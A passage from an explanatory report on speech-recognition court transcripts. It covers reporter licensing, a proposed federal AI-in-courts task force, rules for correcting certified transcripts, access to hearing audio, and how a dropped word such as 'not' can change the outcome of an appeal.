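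The better argument for the licence itself is accountability. A Texas reporter who breaks the mandatory rules of the format manual risks professional discipline, and if the violation is flagrant, a court can require a new record at the reporter's expense. The association adds that American courts can subpoena a transcriber who lives in the United States but may have no practical way to reach one overseas. A court could address that problem more directly by requiring the signer to be a named person it can subpoena, licensed or not.

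Licensing also depends on enforcement. Texas court reporters complained in 2024 that the state's licensing commission was failing to regulate their industry (Torralva, 2024, *Court Reporters Say Texas Judicial Branch Certification Commission ‘Turns a Blind Eye’*). One of them, Jo Holmgren, took the commission to court after it dismissed her complaint about a digital deposition company, which has since gone out of business.

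On chain of custody, the association warns that anyone with free software can edit a digital recording, and that even experts may struggle to detect the edit. This is a real weakness, but shorthand notes also depend on trust, and few people other than reporters can read them, whereas anyone can listen to a recording. A court can reduce the risk by filing the original recording with the clerk straight after the hearing, along with a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can't reveal edits made before it was computed.

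Neutrality is more of a concern in depositions than in court. One side's lawyer recorded Redd and chose the company that transcribed her testimony. Law firms choose and pay freelance reporters too, but those reporters can lose their licence if they favour a client. In a courtroom, the court controls the recording and neither side chooses the transcriber, so the argument for requiring a licence is much weaker there.

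The main arguments against the requirement are cost and supply. Hughey told the court of appeals that the trial judge's order had destroyed his right to litigate in a "cost-conscious manner". Poorer people may have no record at all if they can't get a cheap one, which is why the Family Violence Appellate Project, a legal aid group, brought the California case about electronic recording. AAERT points to the falling number of stenographers. The Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee has also discussed the difficulty of finding court reporters (*Meeting of the Supreme Court Advisory Committee*, 2024).

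The National Court Reporters Association disputes the savings, citing a study of courts in Washington State which concluded that the savings from replacing reporters with recordings would be "minimal at best". The study, prompted by a question to Pierce County's court in late 2018, predates current speech recognition, so it doesn't include the time that software can save on typing. But courts still have to pay for microphones, someone to monitor the equipment and a careful check of the draft, and a budget that leaves these out will overstate the savings.

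Opponents of mandatory licensing can also argue that courts should test transcripts instead of the people who make them. A licence is a weak guarantee of accuracy, since the certified reporters in Philadelphia made mistakes with African American English. The exams measure how fast a person takes shorthand, which has little to do with spotting a plausible wrong word in a machine draft. Courts would learn more from regular audits of finished transcripts.

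Audits can't replace a responsible person, though, because a sample can easily miss the one wrong word that matters to a defendant. A court needs somebody who can explain how that word got into the transcript. The essential requirement seems to be a named person who has listened to the entire recording and answers for the text. Requiring a shorthand licence is one way to find such a person, but it excludes many people who could do the job. There is a separate, stronger case for putting a reporter in the room when a hearing will be hard to record, or when too much depends on it to risk a failed recording.

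Lawmakers could also extend licensing to people who work with recordings. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature defined "digital reporting" as making a verbatim record with recording or transcribing technology approved by the state's supreme court. This approach would keep the work regulated without requiring shorthand. To be useful for software drafts, the licensing exam would have to include correcting a draft against difficult audio.

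### The federal task force bill

The *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, would have a task force study many of these questions. Harriet Hageman, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the House version, H.R. 7997, in March 2026, and the Senate version is S. 4154. The House bill's first step is referral to a committee. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters have to introduce it again.

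The bill would create a 15-member task force under the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. Four members would be federal employees, such as judges, prosecutors or court clerks. The other eleven would have to include a specialist in civil liberties, a member of a professional association for people who make court records, and a judge who has reversed a ruling because of a defect in the record.

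None of those eleven members could work for or contract with a company that develops or sells AI. This restriction protects the task force from vendors' influence, but the bill doesn't similarly bar court reporters, who also have money at stake. The restriction might also leave the task force with too few people who know how the software works, although every member would need expertise in either making court records or the technology courts use for them.

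The Attorney General would have 60 days to set up the task force, which would then have 18 months to report on accuracy, costs, cybersecurity and whether the software alters the words of people with an accent, a dialect or a speech impediment. Even if the bill became law as late as the last days of this Congress, the report would be due around September 2028. It would contain only recommendations. Courts that are buying software now can't wait for the report, but they can examine some of the same issues themselves.

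The most useful questions for the task force concern disclosure. It would consider whether a record that software created or modified should carry a visible label, perhaps permanently, and whether the file should include metadata identifying the tool, its version and any changes the software made.

### A certificate that discloses more

The bill's list is a good start, but it omits what the human reviewer did. Knowing the software's name and version helps a lawyer look up its typical errors, but not find out whether the signer listened to the whole recording or only to the flagged passages. That difference probably has a larger effect on how many errors remain in the transcript.

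What follows is a proposal, not an existing form. It takes the tool and version from the bill, and adds how much of the audio the signer reviewed and which passages remain in doubt. A certificate might read:

> I prepared this transcript by correcting a draft from [product and version], made with its verbatim setting. I was not at the hearing. I listened to all 5 hours and 4 minutes of the court's recording while reading the draft. A colleague typed pages 41 to 46 from the audio without seeing the draft. I could not make out the words at 10:42:15 and 11:07:03, and I am unsure of the name at 14:20:31. The court holds the original recording and the uncorrected draft.

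A reviewer could write most of this in a few minutes if they had kept a log while checking. Some of it has a precedent, since Texas court reporters already have to state on the title page how they recorded the proceedings, such as by machine shorthand. Naming the software there would be a small change.

After *Hughey*, such a certificate would be particularly useful for depositions. An opponent who has to show that a transcript is unreliable could go straight to the three doubtful passages, and would know whether anyone had listened to the rest. The certificate would also help the side relying on the transcript, because a full account of the checking is a good answer to a vague complaint that a computer wrote the transcript.

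Some reporters may worry that admitting doubt will invite challenges, and it probably will invite a few, mostly where they are justified. The greater risk is that people will come to sign "I listened to all of the recording" without thinking. Transcript-editing software could record how much of the audio a reviewer played, and a court could compare that record with the certificate in a sample of cases. The record wouldn't prove that the reviewer paid attention, but it would show that someone who played only two hours of a five-hour hearing had not listened to all of it.

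A permanent banner on every page, which the task force would also consider, seems less useful. It might make readers distrust a carefully corrected transcript, or assume that a transcript without a banner is free of errors. A list of doubtful passages would help them find errors, which a banner would not, so the list belongs on the certificates of people who type from scratch as well.

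## Correcting a transcript after it has been certified

A court can correct a certified transcript even during an appeal, and the federal rule on corrections sets no deadline. Anyone who disputes the text must identify the wrong words and prove what the speaker said instead, which is hard because the best evidence is usually a recording or shorthand notes that someone else holds.

### How a correction works

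In US federal courts, Rule 10(e) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure governs corrections. It covers the last three steps below and leaves the first two to the parties.

1. Someone notices the error and writes down the page, the line and the words they believe the speaker used.
2. They ask the court to preserve the recording or notes, then ask to hear or inspect the passage.
3. They propose the correction to the other side. If both sides agree, they can fix a material error by stipulation, a formal agreement between the parties.
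4. If the other side refuses, they file a motion in the trial court. The rule sends any dispute over "whether the record truly discloses what occurred" to that court, which settles it.
5. The court certifies a supplemental record containing the correction and sends it to the appeal court.

The University of Iowa's *Title II. Appeal From a Judgment or Order of a District Court* lets either the trial court or the court of appeals correct a material error. The trial court can do so before or after it sends the record to the court of appeals. Other deadlines keep running meanwhile. The person appealing generally has 14 days after filing the notice of appeal to order a transcript, and the reporter then has 30 days to finish it unless the clerk allows more. If an error surfaces months later, a party may have to rewrite a brief.

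Some states set stricter deadlines. Oregon's *Rule 3.40. Addition to or Correction of Transcript* gives a party 15 days to file a motion in the trial court, usually counted from the filing of a certificate that the transcript is ready. That is very little time for a lawyer who wasn't at the trial and has thousands of pages to read. Georgia's statute, which Justia reproduces, is closer to the federal rule, but if the parties can't agree, the trial court must hold a hearing, with notice to both sides, and then make the record "conform to the truth".

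The court in *Tenenbaum v. Caldera* (CounselStack) explained that Rule 10(e) allows changes that make the record reflect what happened in the trial court, but doesn't allow a party to add material that court never had. So if a witness meant to say "not" but didn't, the transcript has no error for the court to correct.

A trial judge's decision about correcting a transcript is hard to overturn. In New York the judge is the "final arbiter of the record", according to the Court of Appeals in *People v Bethune* (2017). The trial court in that case had corrected a transcript at the prosecution's request without holding the hearing the defendant had requested. The Court of Appeals thought "better practices could have been observed" but upheld the correction because the judge had not abused his discretion. An appellant who disputes a transcript therefore has to persuade the trial judge first and,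 if that fails, show that the judge's decision was unreasonable and not merely mistaken.

### What overcomes the presumption

A certified federal transcript is presumed correct until someone shows otherwise, so a judge will not change it without evidence of an error. In the decided cases, judges have corrected transcripts based on notes made at the hearing or a reporter's admission of a mistake, but not on a party's unsupported account.

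The clearest success involved shorthand notes. A defendant named Espinal argued on appeal that nobody had sworn in the jury at his trial, since the transcript included no oath, and two other defendants adopted the argument. According to the Eleventh Circuit, the trial judge then certified a supplemental transcript because the reporter's notes showed that the jury had taken the oath and the reporter had accidentally left it out. The correction came in February 2014, two years after the hearing and after Espinal had filed his first brief.

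Court reporters also correct their own certified transcripts. A New York court decision describes a certified transcript of jury selection that contained the line "Mr. Dunbar - number 6". A lawyer queried the line, and the reporter, Laura Farmer, reviewed it and swore in an affidavit that the number should have been 16. The mistake resembles those made by speech recognition software, because "number 6" looks normal on the page. The lawyer caught it because he or she had a reason to question that line and could ask the person who had made the transcript.

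A Georgia prisoner named Smith wanted his trial transcript changed to show that he had worn a stun belt, a restraint that can give the wearer an electric shock. His request failed because he offered no evidence that he had worn one, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the refusal, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The court had the power to correct the transcript, since the same opinion cites a 1915 case under which a judge "may and should correct" an obvious clerical mistake.

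### When a recording and a transcript disagree

In an Arkansas dispute settled in 1998, a man convicted of first-degree murder said the transcript misstated the judge's ruling on his motion to dismiss. Several people who had attended the trial, including a newspaper reporter, swore affidavits agreeing with his lawyer. The appeal court sent the case back, and the trial judge listened to the official recording and found the transcript accurate, according to the opinion on case.law. The judge was probably right to trust the recording over the memories of several apparently independent witnesses, if the sound was clear.

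The judge's check is less reassuring. A separate opinion published by the Arkansas Judiciary notes that he listened to the recording without telling anyone or holding a hearing. The disputed words were also his own. He compared the recording with the transcript, and reading a transcript can influence what a listener hears if the audio is unclear. It would have been safer to have someone type the disputed seconds without seeing the transcript, and to let both sides' lawyers hear them.

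None of these disputes ended with a recording overriding a certified transcript. Published rulings of that kind may be uncommon because parties tend to agree once they hear a clear recording, and an agreement doesn't need a written opinion.

Whether the recording or the transcript should prevail depends partly on how the court captured the hearing. When a court makes its record by electronic recording, the recording is the original and the transcript is derived from it, so a transcript that omits a "not" clearly heard on the recording is wrong. Texas appeals from recorded hearings mostly avoid this conflict because the judges receive the certified recording itself.

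When a reporter takes shorthand, the notes are the original, and any backup audio is only additional evidence. The Court Reporters Board of California tells reporters who are asked to repeat an answer in court to read from their notes, and doesn't allow them to play the backup audio instead. That rule makes sense during a hearing but is a poor reason to ignore the audio in a later dispute about whether the notes are right. A judge should weigh the audio with the notes and the surrounding testimony, because a backup can be incomplete or distorted.

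### Who can get the audio

Under the U.S. Code, anyone can inspect the original notes or recordings for free at the clerk's office, which must keep them for at least ten years. However, a prisoner can't visit the office, and few people besides court reporters can read shorthand notes.

The right doesn't generally extend to a reporter's private backup audio. According to Castro's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 10(e)* (2026), federal courts and judicial policy mostly give the public no right to this audio, though some decisions let a judge allow access when there is a concrete reason to doubt the transcript. California's board likewise regards a backup that a reporter chose to make as the reporter's personal property, unless a law or rule required the reporter to keep it.

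State and local rules vary much more:

| Court | Keeping the recording | Access |
|---|---|---|
| US federal district courts | At least ten years for original notes and recordings | Free inspection at the clerk's office |
| Minnesota state courts | Audio in a secure state repository, with a second copy stored elsewhere | Under public-access rules and court policy; reporters may use backups to prepare transcripts |
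| Toledo Municipal Court, Ohio | A court manager has custody | No release "for any reason, to any person"; the public can buy transcripts |

Minnesota's system protects well against accidental loss. The Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Backup Recording and Redundant Storage Policy* makes the backups the property of the courts, not of individual reporters, and its 2025 version requires daily checks of the backup system. The branch's companion policy, *Storage of Captured Records of Court Proceedings* (2025), establishes the repository.

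At the other extreme, the Toledo Municipal Court's *Rule 40 Recording of Proceedings* lets someone who suspects an error pay for a transcript but not listen to the recording it came from. Read literally, the rule means they have to ask a judge to listen for them.

Constitutional arguments for access to court recordings haven't helped much. Two Michigan litigants, Kolu Stevens and Claudette Greenhoe, sued for recordings of their own hearings, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment gave them no right to the audio, according to Courthouse News' *Sixth Circuit rules against access to court audio records*. The judges pointed out that a party can attend the trial, get a transcript and ask for permission to record, but these options do little for someone who discovers after the trial that the transcript is wrong.

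Courts have reasons to withhold audio. Microphones can pick up private conversations between lawyers and clients, and a recording may include sealed testimony. Steno, a company that handles depositions, releases its backup recordings, which include off-the-record talk, only under a subpoena or court order. But these concerns apply to whole recordings. A judge can listen to a disputed answer in private, or release ten seconds of it to the lawyers, without exposing anything else.

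Even going to court doesn't always get a party the audio. Kareem Russell, whom a federal court sentenced to seven years in prison, received a rough trial transcript full of mistakes and omissions, and the court reporter refused to hand over the recordings. The government had the reporter's laptop forensically examined, but Russell still got no transcript for one day of the trial, according to CA3blog's *Transcript lost, defendant lost*.

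Since November 2026, people in certain Los Angeles cases have been able to request an official audio record of a hearing if no official reporter is present and they can't afford a private one, as Dangelantonio (2026) reports in *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings*.

### Depositions give the witness a second look

A deposition witness can often read the transcript and correct it. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 30(e), which Houston (2020) compares with Idaho's version, the witness or a party must request this before the deposition ends. Once told that the transcript or recording is ready, the witness has 30 days to review it and sign a list of changes "in form or substance", with reasons. The officer in charge of the deposition attaches the list to the certificate.

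Courts disagree about how much a witness may change in a deposition transcript. Most read the rule literally and allow even a direct contradiction, because the other side can still cross-examine the witness on the original answer, according to the opinion in *TAS Distributing Company Inc v. Cummins Inc* (Justia). Others allow only corrections of transcription errors. *A Deposition Is Not a Take Home Examination* (Ruehlmann, 2012) describes the same split, and its title summarizes the objection to allowing more than that. In *Arce v. Chicago Transit Authority* (Finnegan, 2015), the plaintiff's wife submitted 67 changes, and the judge declined to strike them but allowed the transit authority to ask again.

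An influential federal appeals decision from 2000, *Thorn v. Sundstrand*, takes a middle position. It lets a witness change testimony from "what he said to what he meant", but the change can't contradict the transcript unless it plausibly corrects a transcription error, such as a dropped "not". In *McCarver v. PPG Industries, Inc* (2007), the Northern District of Alabama refused a plaintiff's changes because they altered the substance of her testimony.

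Software makes the exception for a dropped "not" more necessary and easier to abuse. A witness who regrets an answer can now plausibly say that the software dropped a word. The recording will usually show whether it did, so lawyers should keep it at least until the case is over.

States also differ on whether a witness must be shown a machine-assisted transcript. Iowa's *Rule 1.709. Reading and signing depositions* requires the witness to see the transcript unless an official or certified reporter took it down and typed it, or the witness and the parties waive the requirement. In Texas, according to the 2010 manual from the Texas Judicial Branch, a transcript must be presented for the witness's signature if the deposition was stenographic, but not if it was recorded. Redd, the witness in *Hughey*, did review her software-made transcript, but the rules as the manual describes them didn't guarantee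 her that chance. Iowa's approach is better suited to software because it requires a witness's review when no certified reporter has vouched for the words.

Under the federal rules, a party that doesn't promptly file a motion about a transcription error in a deposition loses the right to object to it, a rule discussed in Prison Legal News' *Deponents Must Explain Changes to Testimony*. In Texas, a party with good cause can ask for a certified reporter to transcribe the recording again.

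Trial witnesses usually have no such opportunity. A transcript may not exist until someone appeals months later, and witnesses in American courts don't normally receive a copy, so the person who knows best what the answer was doesn't see how it was transcribed. India's criminal courts are an exception, because someone reads the testimony back to the witness.

### Why software errors are harder to correct

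The correction rules depend on somebody noticing a mistake, but a reader has no reason to question a wrong word that seems plausible. The trial lawyer might remember what the witness said but often doesn't handle the appeal. The appellate lawyer reads the transcript without having heard the testimony. That leaves the client to catch the error, and the client may be in prison or have no lawyer.

There may also be no reporter to ask about a disputed passage. When a lawyer queried the Dunbar line, the reporter who had taken it down could review her own work. A contractor who corrects a software draft knows only what was on the recording. If the recording is gone, there is no full account of the hearing that didn't pass through the software.

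Castro, a federal prisoner, describes challenging a stenographer's transcript of his own trial. In May 2025 he listed ten alleged errors, some of which he concedes were weak. The government opposed his motion but suggested that, if the court wanted to investigate, the reporter could confirm the passages or the judge could review them in private. The judge denied the motion, ruling that Castro lacked strong enough proof to overcome the presumption that the transcript was correct, and that any backup audio belonged to the reporter. The judge also didn't recall making one of the disputed remarks. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that it couldn't review the denial because Castro hadn't filed a separate notice of appeal.

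This is Castro's own account, and the transcript may have been right on every point. But he is right that a court can reject a challenge for lack of proof when the best proof is a recording the challenger isn't allowed to hear.

His proposed amendment to Rule 10(e) would require a challenger to identify the exact passage, the proposed correction, its importance to the appeal and a likely source of proof. The challenger would not need to have that proof yet. The court could then order the recording preserved and have a neutral reporter or another judge compare it with the transcript. The result would automatically become part of the appeal, with no second notice.

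Requiring parties to identify the exact passage they dispute should prevent most of the indiscriminate challenges that losing parties would otherwise bring, and an order to preserve one file costs very little. The amendment would do less for people who don't know that their transcript contains an error. When software drafted the transcript, courts could help them more by supplying the recording with the text, as the justice courts in Maricopa County already do with their machine text, and by keeping the recording until every appeal is over.

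### A dropped "not", eight months later

A hypothetical robbery trial takes place in a federal court that records its hearings and uses software to draft the transcripts. An eyewitness says of the defendant, "He was not in the car when I left." The certified transcript omits the word "not". The defendant's new lawyer has read the line several times without suspecting an error. Eight months after the trial, the defendant reads his copy in prison and remembers a different answer.

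| Step | Audio kept | Audio deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The defendant sends his lawyer the page, the line and the missing word | The same |
| Getting the recording | She asks the clerk to preserve it, listens at the clerk's office and hears "not" | She collects the trial lawyer's notes, the software's raw draft and sworn statements from people who were there |
| Asking for agreement | The prosecutor hears the same few seconds and signs a stipulation | The prosecutor relies on the certificate and refuses |
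| Moving in the trial court | Necessary only if the prosecutor refuses; the judge listens and orders the correction | The judge weighs notes and eight-month-old memories against the presumption |
| Supplementing the record | The corrected page goes to the court of appeals, and the lawyer revises her brief | If the judge refuses, the transcript stands, and she files a separate notice of appeal within 14 days |

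If the audio is available, correcting the transcript might take a few days of work. The defense lawyer should still have someone who hasn't seen the transcript listen to the recording and type out the disputed answer, in case the prosecutor says the lawyer heard what her client told her to hear.

Federal clerks have to keep original recordings for ten years, so the situation in the right-hand column would mean that a file was lost or someone had broken the rule. A state court with a shorter retention period might delete the recording routinely.

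Without the audio, the lawyer's best evidence may be elsewhere in the transcript. If the next question was "So where was he?", it fits "not in the car" much better than "in the car". The closing speeches may help too, because a defence lawyer would probably have mentioned an answer as useful as "not in the car" to the jury.

If the software's raw draft contains a "not" that is missing from the certified transcript, a reviewer must have removed it, and the lawyer can show the draft to the judge. If the draft lacks the word too, the lawyer can't tell from it whether the software dropped the word or the witness never said it.

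She could also try to reconstruct the testimony from memory under Rule 10(c), but that rule applies only when no transcript is available, and here a certified one exists. Michigan similarly requires appellate lawyers to ask the trial court to settle the record when nobody can produce a transcript, according to the State Appellate Defender Office's *Ask an appellate attorney*. One wrong word in a complete transcript is in some ways harder to challenge than a missing transcript, because a missing transcript is obvious.

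## What an appeal loses when the record is wrong

Appeal judges usually can't detect a wrong word in a complete transcript, because they have no other account of the hearing to compare it with. If the transcript omits the "not" from "He was not in the car when I left" and nobody notices, the judges will decide the appeal as though the witness had said the defendant was in the car. Someone who appeals a civil case without a transcript usually loses.

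### Why appeal judges depend on the record

An appeal court reads the record of what happened in the trial court instead of hearing witnesses. It considers the lawyers' arguments about that record and decides whether the trial judge made an error serious enough to change the result.

In *Jameson v. Desta* (2018), which Guerrero quotes at length in her 2026 ruling on recorded hearings, the California Supreme Court explained that an appeal court presumes the judgment is correct. Where the record doesn't cover a point, the court assumes whatever supports the judgment. The appellant (the person appealing) has to supply a record that shows the error. If the record is too thin for the court to review an issue, the appellant loses on that issue, however good the argument.

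Barry Jameson, a prisoner, sued a prison doctor for malpractice. He had a fee waiver because he was poor, but the San Diego court had stopped providing reporters for ordinary civil trials. The trial judge ended the case after Jameson's opening statement, and the court of appeal wouldn't consider whether that was right because Jameson had no transcript. The California Supreme Court sided with him, ruling that if a court lets people who can pay bring a private reporter, it must provide an official one, on request, to people with fee waivers.

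It makes sense to put the burden of providing the record on the appellant, because otherwise a losing party could leave out unhelpful pages and ask the court to assume the trial judge erred. But the rule is fair only if the appellant could have obtained a record.

An appellant whose transcript is wrong first has to overcome the presumption that the certified transcript is correct, and then has to show that the trial judge made an error that mattered.

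### The constitutional minimum for people who can't pay

The US Constitution doesn't require states to allow appeals, but a state that allows them can't reserve them for people who can afford a transcript. The Supreme Court established this in *Griffin v. Illinois* (1956). Illinois gave free transcripts only to defendants sentenced to death, and two men convicted of armed robbery couldn't afford one. The court ruled that poor defendants must have as adequate an appeal as those who can buy a transcript.

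*Griffin* allowed states to use something cheaper than a full transcript, but *Draper v. Washington* (1963) required the substitute to be complete enough for proper consideration of the appellant's claims. In *Mayer v. City of Chicago* (1971), the court extended the right to a man whose only punishment was a $500 fine. Once a defendant's grounds of appeal show an apparent need for a full transcript, the state has to prove that a shorter record would be enough.

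In civil cases, the constitutional right is much narrower. In *M.L.B. v. S.L.J.* (1996), a Mississippi mother wanted to appeal against the termination of her parental rights but couldn't pay about $2,350 for the record. The court ruled in her favour because of what she stood to lose, but did not extend the right to civil appeals generally. A tenant or debtor therefore gets little help from these cases.

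These decisions concern whether a poor person has a record and whether it covers enough of the trial. None sets a standard of accuracy, so they offer little to someone whose transcript covers the whole trial but gets a crucial answer wrong.

### California's 2026 ruling

California's Government Code lets courts record misdemeanours, minor infractions and civil cases worth up to $35,000 when no reporter is available. Section 69957 bars recording in other cases, even to make an unofficial record. A lawyer for the state told the justices that the legislature enacted the ban in 2004, before the current shortage of reporters, according to Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court orders electronic recording when court reporters unavailable* (2026). Court reporters' unions have fought attempts to loosen the ban. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), they defeated a 2023 bill that would have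 allowed recording in all civil cases, and a later bill for a three-year recording pilot also failed.

Under *Jameson*, people with fee waivers could ask for a free reporter, but courts often had none available. The person then had to accept a postponement or go ahead without a record. Postponements could last months, a long time for someone seeking a restraining order or child support, and a reporter might not be available on the new date either. A legal aid lawyer in San Diego said in a sworn declaration that more than half of her organisation's clients who faced this choice went ahead without a record. The Family Violence Appellate Project had turned away dozens of abuse survivors because their hearings left no verbatim record, including some whose accounts suggested they had good grounds for appeal.

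Three large courts started recording despite the statute. In September 2024, Los Angeles issued an order allowing a judge to record a civil, family or probate hearing after making six findings, including that the case involved a fundamental right. Santa Clara and Contra Costa issued similar orders. In December 2024, the project and Bay Area Legal Aid filed a case against those three courts and San Diego's directly in the state Supreme Court. The four courts did not dispute the facts, but they wanted permission to record, whereas the two groups wanted them to be required to.

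On 10 August 2026, all seven justices ruled that when someone asks for a verbatim record and can't afford a private reporter, the court must provide a way to get one, and must record the hearing if no official reporter is available. The person doesn't have to be poor enough for an ordinary fee waiver, because a private reporter costs far more than court fees. The duty covers all civil cases, so it is broader than the three courts' own orders. The ban on recording still applies when an official reporter is available.

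Guerrero based the ruling on common law, the rules that judges develop through their decisions. Under the doctrine of *in forma pauperis* ("in the manner of a poor person"), courts can excuse poor people from costs that would keep them out of court. California's courts had already used it in 1974 to let a litigant obtain an injunction without posting a bond, though a statute required the bond to protect the other side. The courts read an exception for poor people into a mandatory statute unless the legislature has plainly ruled one out. Section 69957 doesn't mention people who can't pay, so Guerrero read an exception into it.

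That is a generous reading of a statute that lists the cases where courts may record and forbids recording in all others. But fee statutes can be just as mandatory, and the state's courts have read exceptions into them for over a century. In theory, the legislature can reverse a ruling based on common law by passing a clearer statute. But Guerrero wrote that the court would have "serious doubts" about such a statute's constitutionality, and left open whether due process or equal protection would require recording anyway. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026), a commentary from an appellate law firm, calls this a "not-too-subtle warning" to the legislature.

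The opinion barely addresses accuracy. A footnote refers to existing rules on recording equipment and how staff operate it, but the opinion doesn't mention speech recognition or set any standard for transcribing the recording.

The 2026 opinion also leaves open who pays for the transcript. *Jameson* expressly put off deciding when a poor civil appellant is entitled to a free one. The 2026 opinion refers to a duty to provide "some way for the litigant to obtain" an official record, which could be read to include a transcript, but At the Lectern doubts the phrase is binding because free transcripts weren't at issue. A parent who loses custody could therefore have a recording of the whole hearing and still be unable to appeal because they can't afford to have it transcribed.

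Software is likely to look attractive here in California. For The Record's page *The Superior Court of California, Los Angeles County*, where people order recordings of that court's hearings, offers both speech-to-text and certified transcripts. It warns buyers that the speech-to-text version is only for reviewing and searching a hearing, and that they can't submit it as a certified transcript. People with fee waivers can get a free transcript of a recording for appeals in smaller civil cases, but the 2026 ruling matters most for family, probate and larger civil cases. If courts don't extend the waiver to those cases, some litigants will have machine text that shows what went wrong at their hearing but no transcript that an appeal court will accept.

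### How courts have responded

Four days after the ruling, Santa Clara County Superior Court withdrew its narrower 2024 order and said it would follow the Supreme Court (*Rescission of General Order Regarding Electronic Recording in Specified Proceedings*, 2026). The presiding judge in Los Angeles welcomed the decision, and the court there had begun taking requests for recordings by November.

The formal order names only four courts, as the Coalition to Capture the Record, an advocacy group, pointed out to the Daily Journal. But California's other trial courts have to follow the Supreme Court's interpretation of the law. *What is this lawsuit about?*, by Community Legal Aid SoCal, whose lawyers helped bring the case, therefore correctly says that the new rules apply throughout the state. If a court outside the four refused to record, it would not be disobeying the order itself, and somebody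 would have to challenge the refusal.

A bigger practical weakness is that the duty begins only when somebody asks. Community Legal Aid SoCal believes the ruling requires courts to tell people about their right to a record, but the opinion doesn't address this. Someone without a lawyer may not learn they needed a recording until they try to appeal. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of compliance. The share of hearings that still leave no verbatim record would be a better measure, and the courts already publish it.

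### When part of the record is missing

If there is no transcript, the parties can agree on a written summary of what happened. In California, an appellant can also ask the trial court to approve a "settled statement", which includes a condensed account of the hearing and of each relevant witness's testimony. The other side can object, and the trial judge decides any dispute.

Settled statements can work well for small gaps. In a death penalty case that reached the California Supreme Court in 1992, they covered more than 100 unrecorded conversations between the judge and the lawyers. They work badly for a whole trial, because nobody remembers days of testimony word for word. A person without a lawyer also has to write the summary and defend it against the side that won. *Jameson* therefore rejected the possibility of a settled statement as an excuse for not providing a verbatim record.

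If nobody can reconstruct the missing part of the record, the appellant may get a new trial. Florida's courts ordered one for Randy Chaviano, convicted of murder in 2009, because the court reporter had saved her trial notes in her stenography machine's memory instead of on paper, moved them to her computer and lost them there. Shorthand notes are often computer files, so they can be lost as courtroom recordings can.

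Courts disagree about how much harm the appellant has to prove. In *United States v. Selva* (1977), the federal Fifth Circuit decided that a criminal defendant with a new lawyer on appeal should get a new trial if a substantial and significant part of the record is missing, without having to show any particular harm. A lawyer who wasn't at the trial can't know which errors the missing pages contained. In *United States v. Huggins* (1999), the Fourth Circuit required even a defendant with a new lawyer to show specific prejudice. The missing pages will often be the best evidence of that prejudice, so people with good claims can lose under the Fourth Circuit's test. Under the Fifth Circuit's test, some defendants will get a second trial although nothing went wrong in the first.

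Texas's appellate rules deal directly with failed recordings. An appellant can get a new trial if a significant part of a recording is lost, destroyed or inaudible through no fault of the appellant, if the appeal can't be resolved without it, and if the parties can't agree on a replacement. (The appellant must also have asked for the record on time.)

When a typist repeatedly writes "inaudible" on a page, the appellant can use those gaps as evidence for a new trial. If speech recognition software fills them with guesses and the reviewer leaves the guesses in, the page looks normal, and the appellant's lawyer may never learn that parts of the recording were inaudible.

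### When a complete transcript is wrong

The transcript of Darlie Routier's capital murder trial in Texas shows how many errors a complete, certified record can contain, even when no speech recognition is involved. A jury sentenced her to death in 1997. After doubts arose about the court reporter's work, another reporter checked the transcript against the original notes and backup audio tapes and found about 33,000 errors. The state's highest criminal court accepted the corrected record for nearly all of the trial and upheld the conviction in 2003. The transcript could be corrected because people noticed a problem and tapes existed.

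A single plausible error is less likely to raise doubts, and its effect depends on what the appeal judges have to decide. In the invented robbery trial, the witness said the defendant was not in the car, but the transcript records the opposite. The jurors heard the actual testimony, so the error didn't affect their verdict. It affects only the appeal, because the judges review that verdict using the incorrect transcript.

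The defendant may challenge the sufficiency of the evidence by arguing that it was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict. Under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), the judges read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution. If only the mistranscribed testimony puts the defendant in the car, the judges will count it as evidence that he was there, and the argument fails. If three other witnesses also put him there, the error makes no difference, because the judges would have assumed that the jury believed them.

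Such errors can hurt prosecutors too. If the transcript of a robbery trial leaves out the only answer that identifies the defendant as the robber, the appeal judges may find too little evidence and reverse the conviction. The rule against double jeopardy generally prevents a second trial after that kind of reversal, so an unnoticed transcription error could permanently free a guilty person.

**Objections.** An appeal court normally considers a complaint about evidence only if the lawyer objected at trial and gave the right reason. Otherwise the appellant has to meet a much harder test, usually called plain error. Speech recognition is especially likely to get objections wrong because lawyers make them quickly, often while the witness is still talking. If the draft transcript omits "Objection, hearsay" but keeps the judge's "Overruled", a careful reader will see that something is missing.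 If it omits both, the lawyer will appear not to have objected. An error in the reason can do as much harm, since an objection on one ground doesn't usually preserve another for appeal.

Appeal judges rarely overturn a decision about which witness to believe, partly because they didn't see the witnesses. This limits the harm from transcription errors after a jury trial. An error may make a truthful witness seem to contradict herself, but the judges will usually accept the jury's decision about whether to believe her.

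In a trial without a jury, a judge who writes the decision weeks later may check the testimony in a machine draft or in notes made by software. An error in either can become part of the judge's reason for disbelieving a witness, and the appeal court will then defer to a finding based on words nobody said. The risk is greater in long family cases because, as Community Legal Aid SoCal points out, a different judge may take over and need to know what people said at earlier hearings.

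**Harmless error.** A conviction stands despite a trial judge's mistake if the mistake was harmless. Appeal judges decide this by weighing the mistake against the rest of the evidence, which they mostly read. In the robbery case, the trial judge may have wrongly admitted a confession. If the witness actually said that the defendant was not in the car, the confession probably mattered a great deal. If the transcript omits the "not", an apparently neutral eyewitness supports the confession, and admitting it looks harmless. When the mistake violated the Constitution, the prosecution normally has to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it was harmless, but one wrong word in the transcript can make that much easier.

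Transcript errors probably affect harmless-error review most, because the judges consider how strong the evidence was, and a small change in one answer can alter the balance. They seriously affect sufficiency review only when the prosecution's case was weak. They hardly affect questions of pure law, such as what a statute means. Jury instructions fall in between, because a "not" missing from the transcript of the judge's spoken instruction could be serious, but the court often has a written copy to compare.

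### Is a flawed transcript worse than none?

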